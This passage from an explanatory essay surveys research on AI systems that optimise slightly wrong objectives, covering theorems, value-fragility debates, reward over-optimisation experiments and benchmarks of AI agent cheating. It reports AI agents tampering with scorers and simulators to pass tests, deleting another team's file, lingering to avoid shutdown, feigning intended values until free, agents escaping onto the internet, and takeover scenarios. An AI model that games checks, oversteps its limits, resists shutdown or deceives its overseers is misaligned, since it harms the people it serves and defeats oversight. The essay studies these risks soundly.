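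Cross and colleagues acknowledge that this function is "not particularly natural". In a world with many dimensions, however, a rare error can still span a wide range of conditions. In a cube with 100 dimensions, a region half as wide as the cube in every direction takes up 1/2¹⁰⁰ of the volume, or about one part in 10³⁰. Researchers who sampled states uniformly would almost never land in it. An objective could therefore be wrong throughout that region, with no sudden jump in its scores, and still pass their test. This makes the construction less contrived than a drawing of a spike suggests, but it doesn't make such an objective likely.

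If the researchers tested the worst state itself, any objective that passed would have to match theirs there, so it could not be fully catastrophic. But the spike could still be at a neighboring state that is almost as bad.

In this model, limiting the error at every state would be much safer than only making errors rare, as Cross explains in *When is Unlimited Optimization Catastrophic?*, an informal account of the research. For example, if the railway agent's scores could never be wrong by more than 0.1, it could not score the crash above 0.1 and would never choose it. Cross doubts that anyone could guarantee such a limit in practice, because a mistake about a tiny part of the world would break it.

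### Objectives with the wrong exchange rates

Cross and colleagues also consider what they call a *tradeoff proxy*, which Neth left aside. This proxy rises with every attribute people value but may trade one attribute for another at the wrong rate.

The paper's Theorem 6.1 uses the *Pareto frontier*, the set of states where no attribute can rise without another falling. If the feasible states are bounded, an η-catastrophic tradeoff proxy exists if and only if people give some state on the frontier a value of η or less. A tradeoff proxy can therefore do no worse than lead to the state on the frontier that people like least. In one of the paper's examples, the objective of an agent running a restaurant includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but the agent may still serve as many meals as possible and give up satisfaction entirely.

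In the earlier example of a recommendation system, the squares of four attributes could add up to at most 100, and true utility was the sum of the attributes. The worst states on that frontier put everything into one attribute, such as (10, 0, 0, 0), with a utility of 10. This is lower than both the starting value of 16 and the 14.1 that resulted from leaving two attributes out. But it is better than (0, 0, 0, 0), which an agent optimizing a tradeoff proxy can't end up in, because it could always raise its score by increasing an attribute.

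A tradeoff proxy can be fully catastrophic only if there is a state on the frontier from which you also can't lower any attribute without raising another. Cross and colleagues consider this condition unnatural, and in the real world it is nearly always possible to make things worse in every respect at once.

Theorem 6.1 sets no limit on how wrong the exchange rates are. An objective that valued a customer's satisfaction at a billionth of a meal would meet its conditions, so the theorem is not evidence that slightly wrong exchange rates are dangerous.

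### Valuing a means for its own sake

A more specific error is misreading why people want something. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream while her AI assistant is learning what she likes. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. In the second case, the assistant should look for healthier ice cream, but it may conclude that it should cook vegetables more often.

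This sounds like a mild mistake. An agent that values the means people use might be expected to do things roughly the way a person would. Marklund and colleagues devised a small example in which it does the opposite of what people want. It has three states:

- In the *common state* the reward is 0. If the agent tries to leave, it succeeds with only a small probability ε at each step, so it usually waits a long time.
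- In the *instrumental state* the reward is −1. The agent can stay there or move on.
- In the *terminal state* the reward is M, a large number. The agent then returns to the common state.

People want the highest average reward per step. The agent achieves this by always moving on, which gives an average of ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε). It does worst by staying in the instrumental state forever, which gives an average of −1.

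The *value* of a state, V, is how much the agent can expect to gain in total by starting there and acting optimally, compared with the average. The instrumental state has a low reward but a high value, because the large reward is one step away. Marklund and colleagues say that a proxy reward *conflates* reward and value if it is a mixture of the two:

proxy reward = (1 − d) × reward + d × V,

up to a choice of scale and zero point. Here d is the degree of conflation, between 0 and 1.

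For instance, let ε = 0.01 and M = 1,000. An agent with the correct objective earns about 9.8 per step. If the common state has a value of 0, the instrumental state is worth about 979 and the terminal state about 990. With d = 0.01, staying in the instrumental state gives the agent a proxy reward of 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × 979, or about 8.8 per step. Moving on each time gives about 9.9, so the agent does what people want. With d = 0.02, staying gives about 18.6 and moving on gives about 10.0, so the agent stays, and the true average reward per step falls from 9.8 to −1. Raising the error from 1 to 2 per cent therefore changes the result from harmless to the worst possible, with no intermediate outcome.

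Any fixed degree of conflation d, however small, leads to an average of −1 if M is large enough and ε is small enough (Theorem 1 of the paper). The proof shows that ε < d/3 and M > 9/d² are sufficient, though not necessary. For d = 0.01, that means ε below 1/300 and M above 90,000. The smaller the error, the more extreme the environment has to be for the proof to apply, so no single size of error is dangerous in every environment.

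Marklund and colleagues expect trouble when an agent cannot often return to states with high rewards but can linger in states that are valuable only as steps towards them. They imagine an AI therapist that treats people with obsessive compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer. An AI that learned from their transcripts to value the short exercises could repeat them indefinitely. It would have no reason to cure the patient, because a cured patient would leave and earn it no more reward. Similarly, if people want an agent to shut down and it gets some reward for each step towards shutting down, it has a reason to stay on and keep taking those steps.

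A common method of reward learning gives us reason to expect conflation in trained systems. People compare pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour, and engineers fit a reward function to their choices. The method assumes that people judge only what happens in each clip, but people also consider what is likely to happen next. Marklund and colleagues model such people and prove that if each clip covers one step, and the data are unlimited and varied enough, the method learns V instead of the reward, which is conflation of degree 1. With this degree of conflation, the agent in the three-state example averages −1 for any ε between 0 and 1 if M > (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²). When ε = 0.01, M need only be slightly more than 1. With longer clips, the method learns some mixture of reward and value.

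Something like this happened in a 2018 experiment in which Ibarz and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games with learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player must use a ladder to reach a key. The learned reward gave credit for getting close to the key, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

That was harmless, as Marklund and colleagues point out, and the developer of an AI therapist would soon notice if no patient ever got better. They worry that fixing one such fault leaves others undiscovered. They also say that their theorem about slight conflation covers only the three-state example, and that a real learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value.

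### How much information a safe objective needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy consider a much broader class of errors in a later paper, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. A *consequentialist* objective scores outcomes regardless of how the agent brings them about, so a designer can reward an AI for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it. A *deontological* objective scores the actions themselves, for example by how closely they match what a person would do.

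Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two baselines. The *contemporary value*, V₀, is the best expected result of behaviour chosen without any information about the environment or what people want. Their example is a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network, which would fall over and lie on the floor. The *primordial value*, V̄, is the best expected result when a very capable agent maximises an objective chosen without that information, which would probably turn the world into something people would not recognise. A result is catastrophic if its expected value is below a threshold V† between V̄ + σ̄/2 and V₀, where σ̄ is the standard deviation of the results of maximising the uninformed objective.

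Random behaviour is safe on these assumptions because large-scale harm takes skill. In one of the paper's examples, an AI maintains the software for an energy grid. If it acted at random, it would struggle even to propose a change that its colleagues would accept. Now suppose it is very capable and its objective is to reduce outages and pass periodic simulation tests. Most outages occur because sensors trigger a protective shutdown, so the AI makes the sensors' thresholds less strict. It then alters the simulator so that the software keeps passing the tests. Outages become less frequent, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises.

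The assumption is less plausible for an AI that already directly controls something dangerous. For example, random commands to the valves of a chemical plant could kill people. The assumption fits best when the existing arrangements are good and have safeguards against accidents.

The paper's main theorem gives a minimum for the information that a safe objective must contain. Let r* be the true reward function and r̂ the proxy. If a fully informed agent maximises r̂ and the expected result is at least V†, then

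I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2).

I(r*; r̂) is the information, in bits, that the proxy contains about the true reward. D is a measure of the difference between two probabilities:

D(a ‖ b) = a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

The number p measures *attainability*. Each outcome has some probability that a capable agent would bring it about if it tried, averaged over all the environments the agent might face. The highest of these probabilities is p.

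D roughly reflects how many bits it takes to identify one safe outcome. Identifying only one is not enough, because the designer fixes the objective before knowing which outcomes will be attainable. If the first safe outcome turns out to be impossible, the agent needs another. The designer has to identify about 1/p safe outcomes to make it likely that the agent can reach one of them.

The size of this minimum depends on V†, V̄ + σ̄/2 and p. If V† is 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the objective then needs at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which designers could easily supply. Reducing V̄ + σ̄/2 to one in a million increases D only to about 9 bits. The requirement becomes prohibitive only if an uninformed objective has almost no chance of leading to a good outcome.

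Marklund and colleagues think this is the realistic case. For their coding agent, an outcome is a complete record of future prompts, data and logs, and specifying one might take terabytes. A sufficient list might contain millions or billions of outcomes.

This estimate relies on the strong assumption that the rewards of different outcomes are statistically independent. Learning that a day-long blackout is bad would then give the agent no information about a blackout that lasts a minute longer. Marklund and colleagues prove a second theorem that allows for groups of outcomes with the same reward. The formula is the same, except that p is now the attainability of a group. They argue that p will still be tiny, but they assume that all outcomes in a group are equally attainable.

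That is reasonable for groups of nearly identical outcomes, but less so for broad ones. If "the grid keeps running and nobody gets hurt" were a single group, a capable agent could reach it in almost any environment, and 1/p would be close to 1. The theorems are a strong argument that nobody can make an objective safe by specifying outcomes one at a time, but they are much less informative about an AI that generalises from examples roughly as people do.

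Marklund and colleagues also limit their result to objectives that score outcomes and to designers who set the objective once, in advance. They suggest that an agent that kept learning what people want might avoid the problem. They note that companies often train an AI by reinforcement learning, stop early and deploy it without further training. Such a system is not explicitly maximising anything when people use it. It may behave as if it were, but they leave this question to future work.

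### Whether training would produce a catastrophic objective

Cross and colleagues prove that catastrophic objectives can pass certain checks. They do not estimate how often training would produce one, and they expect that under a strict check "the most natural proxies will be well-aligned with humanity". Such an objective could be possible but very unlikely. Suppose that one of the railway agent's four scores, chosen at random, is replaced with a random number between 0 and 1, and the other three are correct. Three times out of four, the agent still prefers the setting people like best. It prefers the crash only if the crash's score is the one replaced and the new score is above 0.9, which has a probability of 1/4 × 1/10, or 2.5 per cent.

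With more settings the risk can be much higher, even if errors are rarer. Suppose a junction has a million settings, and people score the best of them at 0.9. The agent scores 100 of the settings at random and the rest correctly, so its error rate is only one in ten thousand. But the chance that at least one of the 100 gets a score above 0.9 is 1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰, or more than 99.99 per cent, and a strong enough optimiser will choose a setting with such a score. If nine in ten settings cause a crash, its choice will cause one about nine times in ten. This happens because the agent searches all the settings for the highest score, and the highest score is almost always an error.

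Both calculations assume that errors are random and independent. The errors of a trained neural network have patterns, so a realistic estimate would need a probability for each objective that training might produce. One natural choice is a *simplicity prior*, which gives a higher probability to functions that a shorter program can compute. Some evidence suggests that machine learning favours simple functions, and an objective that matches human values except for one arbitrary spike doesn't seem simple.

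But a program's length depends on the programming language. The catastrophic objective is extremely simple in a language that has a one-symbol command for it. Cross and colleagues note that the choice of language (formally, of a universal Turing machine) can make the probability of a given objective as large or as small as one likes. Marklund and colleagues avoid this problem in their work on reward learning by starting from a particular training method, but their theorem about severe misalignment from that method applies only to a world with three states.

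The proofs also concern the limit of very strong optimisation, where k grows without bound, and nobody knows what value of k would describe a real AI. In the junction with a million settings and one overrated crash, people would be very happy with the agent at k = 50 and horrified by it at k = 150. This is why Cross and colleagues recommend research on AI designs that limit optimisation, such as quantilisers, which pick at random from their better options.

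To estimate the probability of catastrophe, they suggest choosing a programming language whose measure of simplicity matches the biases of a real learning algorithm. That would connect their theorems to what training produces, but they have not yet done it.

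## Whether an objective that is mostly right keeps most of what people value

Cross and colleagues proved that an objective can be almost entirely right and still lead to catastrophe, but they expect most objectives that pass a strict check to be fine. The dispute over whether an ordinary, nearly right objective would lead to disaster is older, and people argue it mainly from examples. The best-known examples come from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns of extinction from AI.

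### The argument that value is fragile

Yudkowsky argued in 2009 that human value is fragile because it has many parts, and losing any one of several would make the future worthless even if all the others survived. An AI that had nearly all of people's values but lacked their dislike of repetition might work out the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time. An AI that valued the feeling of making a discovery or helping a friend, but not the discovery or the friend, might supply only the feelings. An AI that valued everything except conscious experience might build a civilisation that made real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them. In *In Praise of Boredom*, from the same month, Yudkowsky put sympathy, boredom and consciousness at the top of a list of qualities whose loss would remove most of the future's expected value.

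Yudkowsky argues that human boredom is an accident of evolution, and that a superintelligence would see nothing wrong with endless repetition. An efficient agent, he says, explores only until it has found a good option and then sticks to it. Some readers objected that minds competing in a changing world would have to keep exploring, and would therefore keep something like boredom. That may be true if there are many evenly matched AIs, but it isn't reassuring if one AI is far ahead of everything else.

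Yudkowsky was comparing these futures with the best ones possible, not with the present. A future that repeats one perfect moment might have no pain, poverty or death, and some people would gladly trade today's world for it. In Neth's terms, the ideal proxy loss is enormous, but the actual proxy loss could be zero or negative. The boredom example is therefore better evidence that an AI with a slightly wrong objective would waste the future than that it would do drastic harm to people alive today.

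### Learned values and the differences among people

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, objects that each of Yudkowsky's examples removes a whole component of human values, which is not a small error, so the examples don't show much about what happens when every component is slightly off. Grace compares this to calling human faces fragile because a face without a nose hardly looks like a face. AI systems that have learned to produce faces from photographs almost never leave out the nose. A person writing down human values from memory might leave out boredom, much as a child drawing a face from memory might leave out the nose. Grace guesses that writing values down seemed closer to the plan in 2009, before AI systems learned so much from examples.

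Grace also points out that people are already misaligned with one another. They would probably still disagree after a great deal of reflection, and even one person might reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection went. Human values therefore cover a region rather than a single point. If an AI's values fell within that region, the future would be no worse, on average, than one shaped by other people's values. This could still be a large loss to someone who expected a share in shaping the future and thinks other people would shape it very badly. A wider region also includes values that most people do not share but that incentives keep harmless, as when a cruel person behaves well out of self-interest. Grace expects incentives to keep fewer such values harmless in very capable agents.

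An AI that learns from a limited number of examples will get some things slightly wrong, but more data reduces the error. People seem to learn their values partly from examples too, so an AI might differ from a person no more than people differ from one another. Grace makes an exception for an AI that acquires some unrelated goal, understands its situation and pretends to have the intended values until it is free to act, because its real values could be almost anything. If training avoids that, Grace finds it hard to describe any slight difference that would be catastrophic. For example, an AI that cared a little too much about satisfaction and a little too little about joy doesn't seem catastrophic.

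The face analogy is limited because a face generator produces typical faces, while an AI that optimised a learned concept of value would look for whatever scored highest. That is more like searching all possible pictures for the one that a face detector rates most facelike, and such searches often turn up patterns that nobody would take for a face. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith bases the general argument on the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, under which the outcome that scores highest on a slightly wrong objective could be no better for people than one picked at random. He does not think the argument is conclusive, because it still needs an explanation of when and why a slightly wrong objective stops tracking the right one.

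It also applies only to an AI that searches for the highest score, and Grace doubts that companies will want many such systems. If a small mistake in a maximiser's goal tends to spoil the result, its users have a reason to prefer a less extreme AI. An AI could help make Walmart profitable by doing the kinds of things good managers do, without looking for the most extreme way to raise profits. But Grace acknowledges that this incentive is weaker when the damage falls on other people.

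### Whether the argument condemns other people too

If small differences in values are ruinous under strong optimisation, differences between people should be ruinous too. Carlsmith has friends who would be content with the same wonderful experience forever, or with a life of pleasant illusions. By Yudkowsky's standard, their preferences would leave the future empty of value. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, share much with negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer it to contain nothing.

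Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral theories to the train lines around San Francisco. Several lines share a stretch of track, so a passenger's choice of line doesn't matter until the lines separate and end up far apart. Similarly, most moral theories agree that stealing from the poor is wrong, because people designed the theories to fit familiar cases, but they disagree widely about what to do with a galaxy.

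Carlsmith is wary of this reasoning because one could conclude from it that nobody can trust anyone else with the future, or even the person they will be next year. He thinks a great many people would do far better with such power than an AI with an unrelated goal. If so, value is less fragile than the boredom example suggests, at least when the differences are of the kinds found among people.

But people's record of living with one another's different values is weak evidence that small differences are safe, because nobody has ever had the power to rearrange the world to suit one set of values. Bengio attributes the lack of catastrophes to people holding one another in check. If he is right, the record would look much the same whether or not a slightly wrong objective would lose most of what people value.

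### The 2025 book and MacAskill's reply

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, argue that developers using current methods will not give an AI even a nearly right objective. Their thesis, which *IABIED Book Review* quotes, is that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like today's techniques and understanding, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die".

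The book's main analogy is with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on their genes, and left people with a taste for sweet food because sugar was a good source of energy. People then invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides almost no energy, and contraceptives, which separate sex from reproduction. An observer of early humans could hardly have predicted either. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the link between what developers train an AI to do and what it ends up wanting to be just as complicated. They think some of the complications would appear only after the AI had reflected on its own goals or built further AIs, when it would be too late to fix them.

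The philosopher William MacAskill replied in 2025 that evolution helps explain why training can have unexpected results but is a poor guide to how hard alignment is. Evolution had no aim of producing creatures that would go on maximising their descendants in new environments, whereas developers are trying to build AI that keeps to its intended goals in new environments. Developers can also watch an AI in a wide range of situations, including ones designed to provoke bad behaviour, and partly inspect its internal workings. They can train it not to seek power, whereas evolution rewarded power-seeking. MacAskill saw plenty of examples of imperfect alignment but much less evidence for the kind of misalignment that would lead an AI to seize control. He added that even a badly misaligned AI might be averse to risk and prefer a modest, secure arrangement to a gamble on taking over.

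Defenders of the book agree that alignment does not have to be perfect, but they worry that a more capable AI has more options. A mix of drives that leads to good behaviour when an AI has few options may favour something quite different when it has many, just as people's taste for sweetness led them to sweeteners once they could manufacture them. Developers also cannot easily test an AI in the situation that matters most. A ruler who gives a general one new soldier a day learns little from the general's early loyalty about what the general will do once the army is big enough for a coup. Even a risk-averse AI would face a risk in leaving people in charge, since they might build a rival.

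MacAskill's list of differences greatly weakens the inference from evolution to near-certain failure. It does not show that developers will succeed, because all of their advantages depend on tests and corrections that keep working as the AI becomes more capable. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of the book, counts the difficulty of alignment among the questions still open. MacAskill also judged the evidence before the summer of 2026. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recounts how AI agents at OpenAI got loose on the internet that summer, hacked other companies and worked together to acquire resources.

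### Why the size of an error is not one number

Both sides talk about values that are close to people's or far from them, as if a single number could measure the distance. A simple example shows why it can't. Suppose that an AI divides a fixed stock of resources between human welfare and paperclips, which stand for anything people don't care about. If people's share is h, the AI maximises

w × v(h) + (1 − w) × v(1 − h),

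where w is the weight it gives to people and v describes how value grows with resources. A perfect objective would have w = 1. The table gives people's share for a weight that is nearly right and for one that is nearly as wrong as possible.

| How value grows with resources | People's share if w = 0.99 | People's share if w = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Linearly | 100% | 0% |
| As the square root | 99.99% | 0.01% |
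| As the logarithm | 99% | 1% |

If value is linear, every unit of resources counts as much as the last, so the AI gives everything to whichever use has the higher weight. People would get everything at a weight of 0.51 and nothing at 0.49. If value is logarithmic, the AI moves resources between the two uses until one more unit would add the same amount to its score in either. This happens when w/h = (1 − w)/(1 − h), so people's share, h, equals their weight, w.

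High weights protect people only if the objective includes everything they need. Suppose people need both air and comforts, and their welfare is √(air × comforts), with each measured as a fraction of the stock. The best division is half and half, which gives a welfare of 0.5. An AI with logarithmic values gives comforts a weight of 0.99 and paperclips 0.01, but its objective omits air. It spends 99 per cent of the stock on comforts and nothing on air, so everyone suffocates and welfare is zero.

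Now suppose the objective does include air, but with a weight of only 0.05, against 0.94 for comforts and 0.01 for paperclips. Welfare is then √(0.05 × 0.94), or about 0.22, a little under half of the best possible. This illustrates Grace's distinction between removing a component and getting its size wrong. But if the objective were linear, the AI would put everything into comforts, and welfare would again be zero even though the objective included air.

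So an AI whose objective was "99 per cent right" could leave people with everything, with 99 per cent, or with nothing. The outcome would depend on whether anything essential was missing and whether the AI's values had diminishing returns. Carlsmith mentions the hope that human values might *saturate*, so that after a certain point more resources hardly matter to people and they can be generous to others. He asks whether developers could give an AI values that saturate too.

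### Whether a little concern would keep people alive

The outcomes in the column for a weight of 0.01 are better for people than they look, because 1 per cent of everything a superintelligence could control would be a vast amount. People now live on the Earth's share of the Sun's light, which is only about one two-billionth. An AI with logarithmic values could leave the Earth its sunlight even if it gave people a weight of one in a billion. With square-root values, the weight would have to be at least about one in 45,000. With linear values, no weight below one half would be enough.

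Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop the training of AI on human feedback, made this kind of argument in a 2023 exchange with Soares. In his view, people care at least slightly about what weaker creatures want, even creatures that can do nothing for them, and an AI might well end up caring slightly about people too. Even slight concern could be enough, because keeping people alive would take only a tiny fraction of the AI's resources.

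Soares thought an AI's slight concern for people would probably be directed at the wrong thing. An AI with many odd drives might care a little about something connected with people without caring whether actual people get what they want. If it liked human conversation, it might satisfy that drive better by replacing people with machines that chatted more efficiently. Christiano meant respect for the wishes of creatures that already exist, which he thought a mind could fairly naturally acquire, but Soares considered this one narrow possibility among many. This is the same dispute about fragility, except that here only a tiny part of the AI's objective would need to be right.

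An AI's slight concern for people also protects them much better when they are merely in its way than when they threaten it. Suppose an AI gives a weight of one in a million to people's survival and the rest to gaining control. To spare everyone, it would accept a drop of about one in a million in its chance of success, but not a larger one. It would kill everyone if that raised its chance by even one in a hundred thousand. Sparing people is likely to reduce that chance most while they can still resist.

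Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has since tried to estimate how many people would die if misaligned AIs took over. He separates deaths during the takeover from deaths caused by the AIs' later industrial expansion. Even a small motive to keep people alive could prevent the later deaths. He thinks a takeover could kill a large part of humanity but probably not everyone, though he admits this is speculative. His reasons include that AIs might spare people because they care slightly about them, or for the sake of trade.

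People could survive on these terms and still lose most of what they value. If the AI left the Earth alone, someone who mainly wants a safe and comfortable life here would lose little, but someone who hopes that humanity will one day fill the galaxy with flourishing lives would lose nearly all of what they hoped for.

### Near misses that are worse than indifference

An AI that cared nothing for people might kill them, but it would have no reason to keep them alive in misery. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, has argued that an AI with almost the right values could therefore be worse. If its objective included keeping as many people alive as possible for as long as possible, but omitted their freedom from pain, it might fill the universe with people who suffered and could not die. So the outcome need not improve steadily as an AI's values come closer to people's, and could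 first become much worse than an empty universe.

The most extreme case is an objective that is correct except for a reversed sign. If developers described human values in perfect detail and a bug then made the AI minimise the score, the accuracy of the description would make the result worse. Something similar happened on a small scale at OpenAI in 2019, when a coding error reversed the reward for a language model during training. OpenAI had told human raters to give sexually explicit text very low scores, so the model learned to write only sexually explicit text, and its English remained fluent.

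Tomasik's point implies that alignment research could be harmful overall even if it makes success more likely. Suppose a successful outcome is worth 100, an empty universe 0 and a near miss full of suffering −1,000. If some research raises the chance of success from 10 to 20 per cent, but also raises the chance of the near miss from 0.1 to 1.5 per cent, the expected gain is 10 and the expected loss is 14, so the research does more harm than good. If the near miss were only as bad as success is good, at −100, the expected loss would be 1.4 and the research would be well worth doing. Nobody has reliable figures for these chances, and people who agreed on them could still disagree about the research, because they differ over how much happiness would make up for extreme suffering.

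## What trained AI systems show about capability and misbehaviour

The arguments so far rest mostly on theorems and imagined agents, but one consequence of premise 2 can be tested. If several systems pursue the same flawed objective, the ones with more optimisation power should score better on it and, beyond some point, serve people worse. Researchers have looked for this pattern in small simulated worlds and in language models. More recently, they have counted how often commercial AI agents cheat, which is a related but different question.

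### Simulated agents with the wrong reward

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and an algorithm adjusts it towards those that earn more reward. The agents acted in simulators of road traffic, a government's response to COVID-19 and insulin treatment for diabetes, and in the Atari game Riverraid. The researchers wrote nine proxy rewards across the four settings, each paired with a true reward. They varied the agents' capability by changing their neural network size, training length, action precision and observation quality.

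In one traffic task, a self-driving car has to merge onto a highway full of human drivers. The true reward favours short commutes, but the proxy reward favours a high average speed. Agents with small networks learn to merge, which slows the other cars slightly. Agents with larger networks keep the car stopped on the ramp. The cars on the highway far outnumber it and no longer have to make room, so the average speed rises. But the average commute gets longer because the people in the stopped car are stuck.

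The true reward fell in five of the nine cases as the networks grew. In four of the five it fell abruptly, at a size where the agent switched to a different strategy, as the car did when it stopped merging, so the drop was hard to predict from the trend among smaller networks. Most of the proxies were not obviously bad, since Pan and colleagues found that proxy and true reward usually remained positively correlated even where the agents exploited the difference between them. The merging task was an exception.

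In the other four cases, larger networks did no such damage. One Riverraid proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the larger networks flew so much better that they also scored more points. The size of the harm is also hard to judge, because it depends on what the researchers chose as the true reward. In the diabetes simulator, the proxy was the patient's health risk and the true reward was based on the cost of treatment. The larger networks gave more insulin, which made the patient safer and the treatment more expensive. So the experiments are good evidence that a proxy can be adequate for a weak agent and bad for a stronger one, but they provide little evidence about how much harm could result.

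### Over-optimising a learned reward

Developers often train language models with a *reward model*, a neural network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured what happens as a language model's answers are optimised more strongly for the reward model's score. Having people judge the answers at every stage would have cost too much, so the researchers instead used a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict those labels.

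They optimised against the proxies in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model so that its answers score higher. With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell as optimisation continued.

To measure the amount of optimisation, they used d = √KL. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the distribution of answers has moved from that of the original model. For best-of-n sampling, KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n. The change in the gold score, R, fitted these formulas:

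- Best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α reflects how much the answers improve at first and β how quickly the proxy stops being a good guide. Both depend on the proxy and the method. For illustration, suppose that α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n sampling. With n = 1,000, KL is 6.91 − 1.00 = 5.91, so d is 2.43 and R is 2.43 × (1 − 0.25 × 2.43), or about 0.95. The same calculation for other values of n gives:

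| Answers to choose from (n) | KL | d | Change in gold score (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Best-of-n sampling is a weak form of optimisation. With these coefficients, the whole gain would disappear only when n reached about 24 million answers. Gao and colleagues proposed the formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000 well.

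Over-optimisation was less severe with larger proxies and with proxies trained on more data. Making the language model larger, however, did not make over-optimisation worse. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL for models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and the gap between the proxy and gold scores was almost the same. In this experiment, the damage depended on how hard the researchers optimised, not on how capable the model was. They tried only two sizes, though, and thought that neither model was capable enough to manipulate the proxy. They warned that their formulas might fail for models that could.

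Some later methods train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score.

How far it is safe to optimise depends on how much the proxy has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a rule for this from a simplified model. If M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the limit on KL, the best achievable gain is roughly proportional to √min(log M, K). Raising K much above log M therefore brings no benefit and risks over-optimisation. They tested the effect of data using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gain followed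 √log M closely, although plain log M fitted nearly as well. The safe amount of optimisation therefore increases with more data, but very slowly. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, doubling it would require going from a thousand comparisons to a trillion.

Some errors in a reward do no damage. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, proved in a simplified reinforcement learning setting that wrongly scoring an answer the model almost never gives has a negligible effect on training. Scoring a mediocre answer too low can even help, because the model might otherwise get stuck on it. This partly answers Cross and colleagues, whose catastrophic objectives can be wrong about only a few rare states, because training might never lead an agent to those states. But the guarantee covers a fixed length of training, and the wrongly scored answers must be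 exponentially rarer as that length grows.

### How often current models cheat

AI agents now write software and operate computers, and developers train them partly on tasks that a program checks. An agent can pass such a check by doing the work or by tampering with the check. In December 2026, the security start-up Gray Swan published a comparison of how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test of 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. One agent, told to free up space in a shared store of software files, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using.

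The table gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. The figures come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and InternetUA's Ukrainian-language report on it, *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Agents Cheat Far Less Than Competitors* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
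| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are among the most capable models in the world, so these results are strong evidence against the idea that more capable models cheat more often. They don't show that capability itself reduces cheating, because the companies also train their models differently. In the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI's) tests of hacking skills, reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model tried to cheat at least sometimes, and the rate also showed no clear trend with capability. AISI thinks the details of training matter a great deal.

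Cheating rates also depend heavily on the test. NIST, the US standards agency, looked for agents that had found solutions online to 40 hacking tasks, and identified only three cases for OpenAI's GPT-5 and one for its o3. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 1,518 runs by 22 models on 23 hacking tasks. When the models were not told to avoid cheating, 37.1 per cent of the runs that passed involved it. Part of the gap arises because Kouremetis also counted agents that read the answer from the testing system itself, and reported cheating as a share of passes instead of all attempts.

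Task difficulty may matter most in whether a model cheats. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. Thaman suggests that training suppresses cheating only while the model can find an honest solution. If so, some of the strongest models may do well in Gray Swan's comparison partly because they find ordinary tasks easy, and they might cheat more on tasks as hard for them as ordinary tasks are for weaker models.

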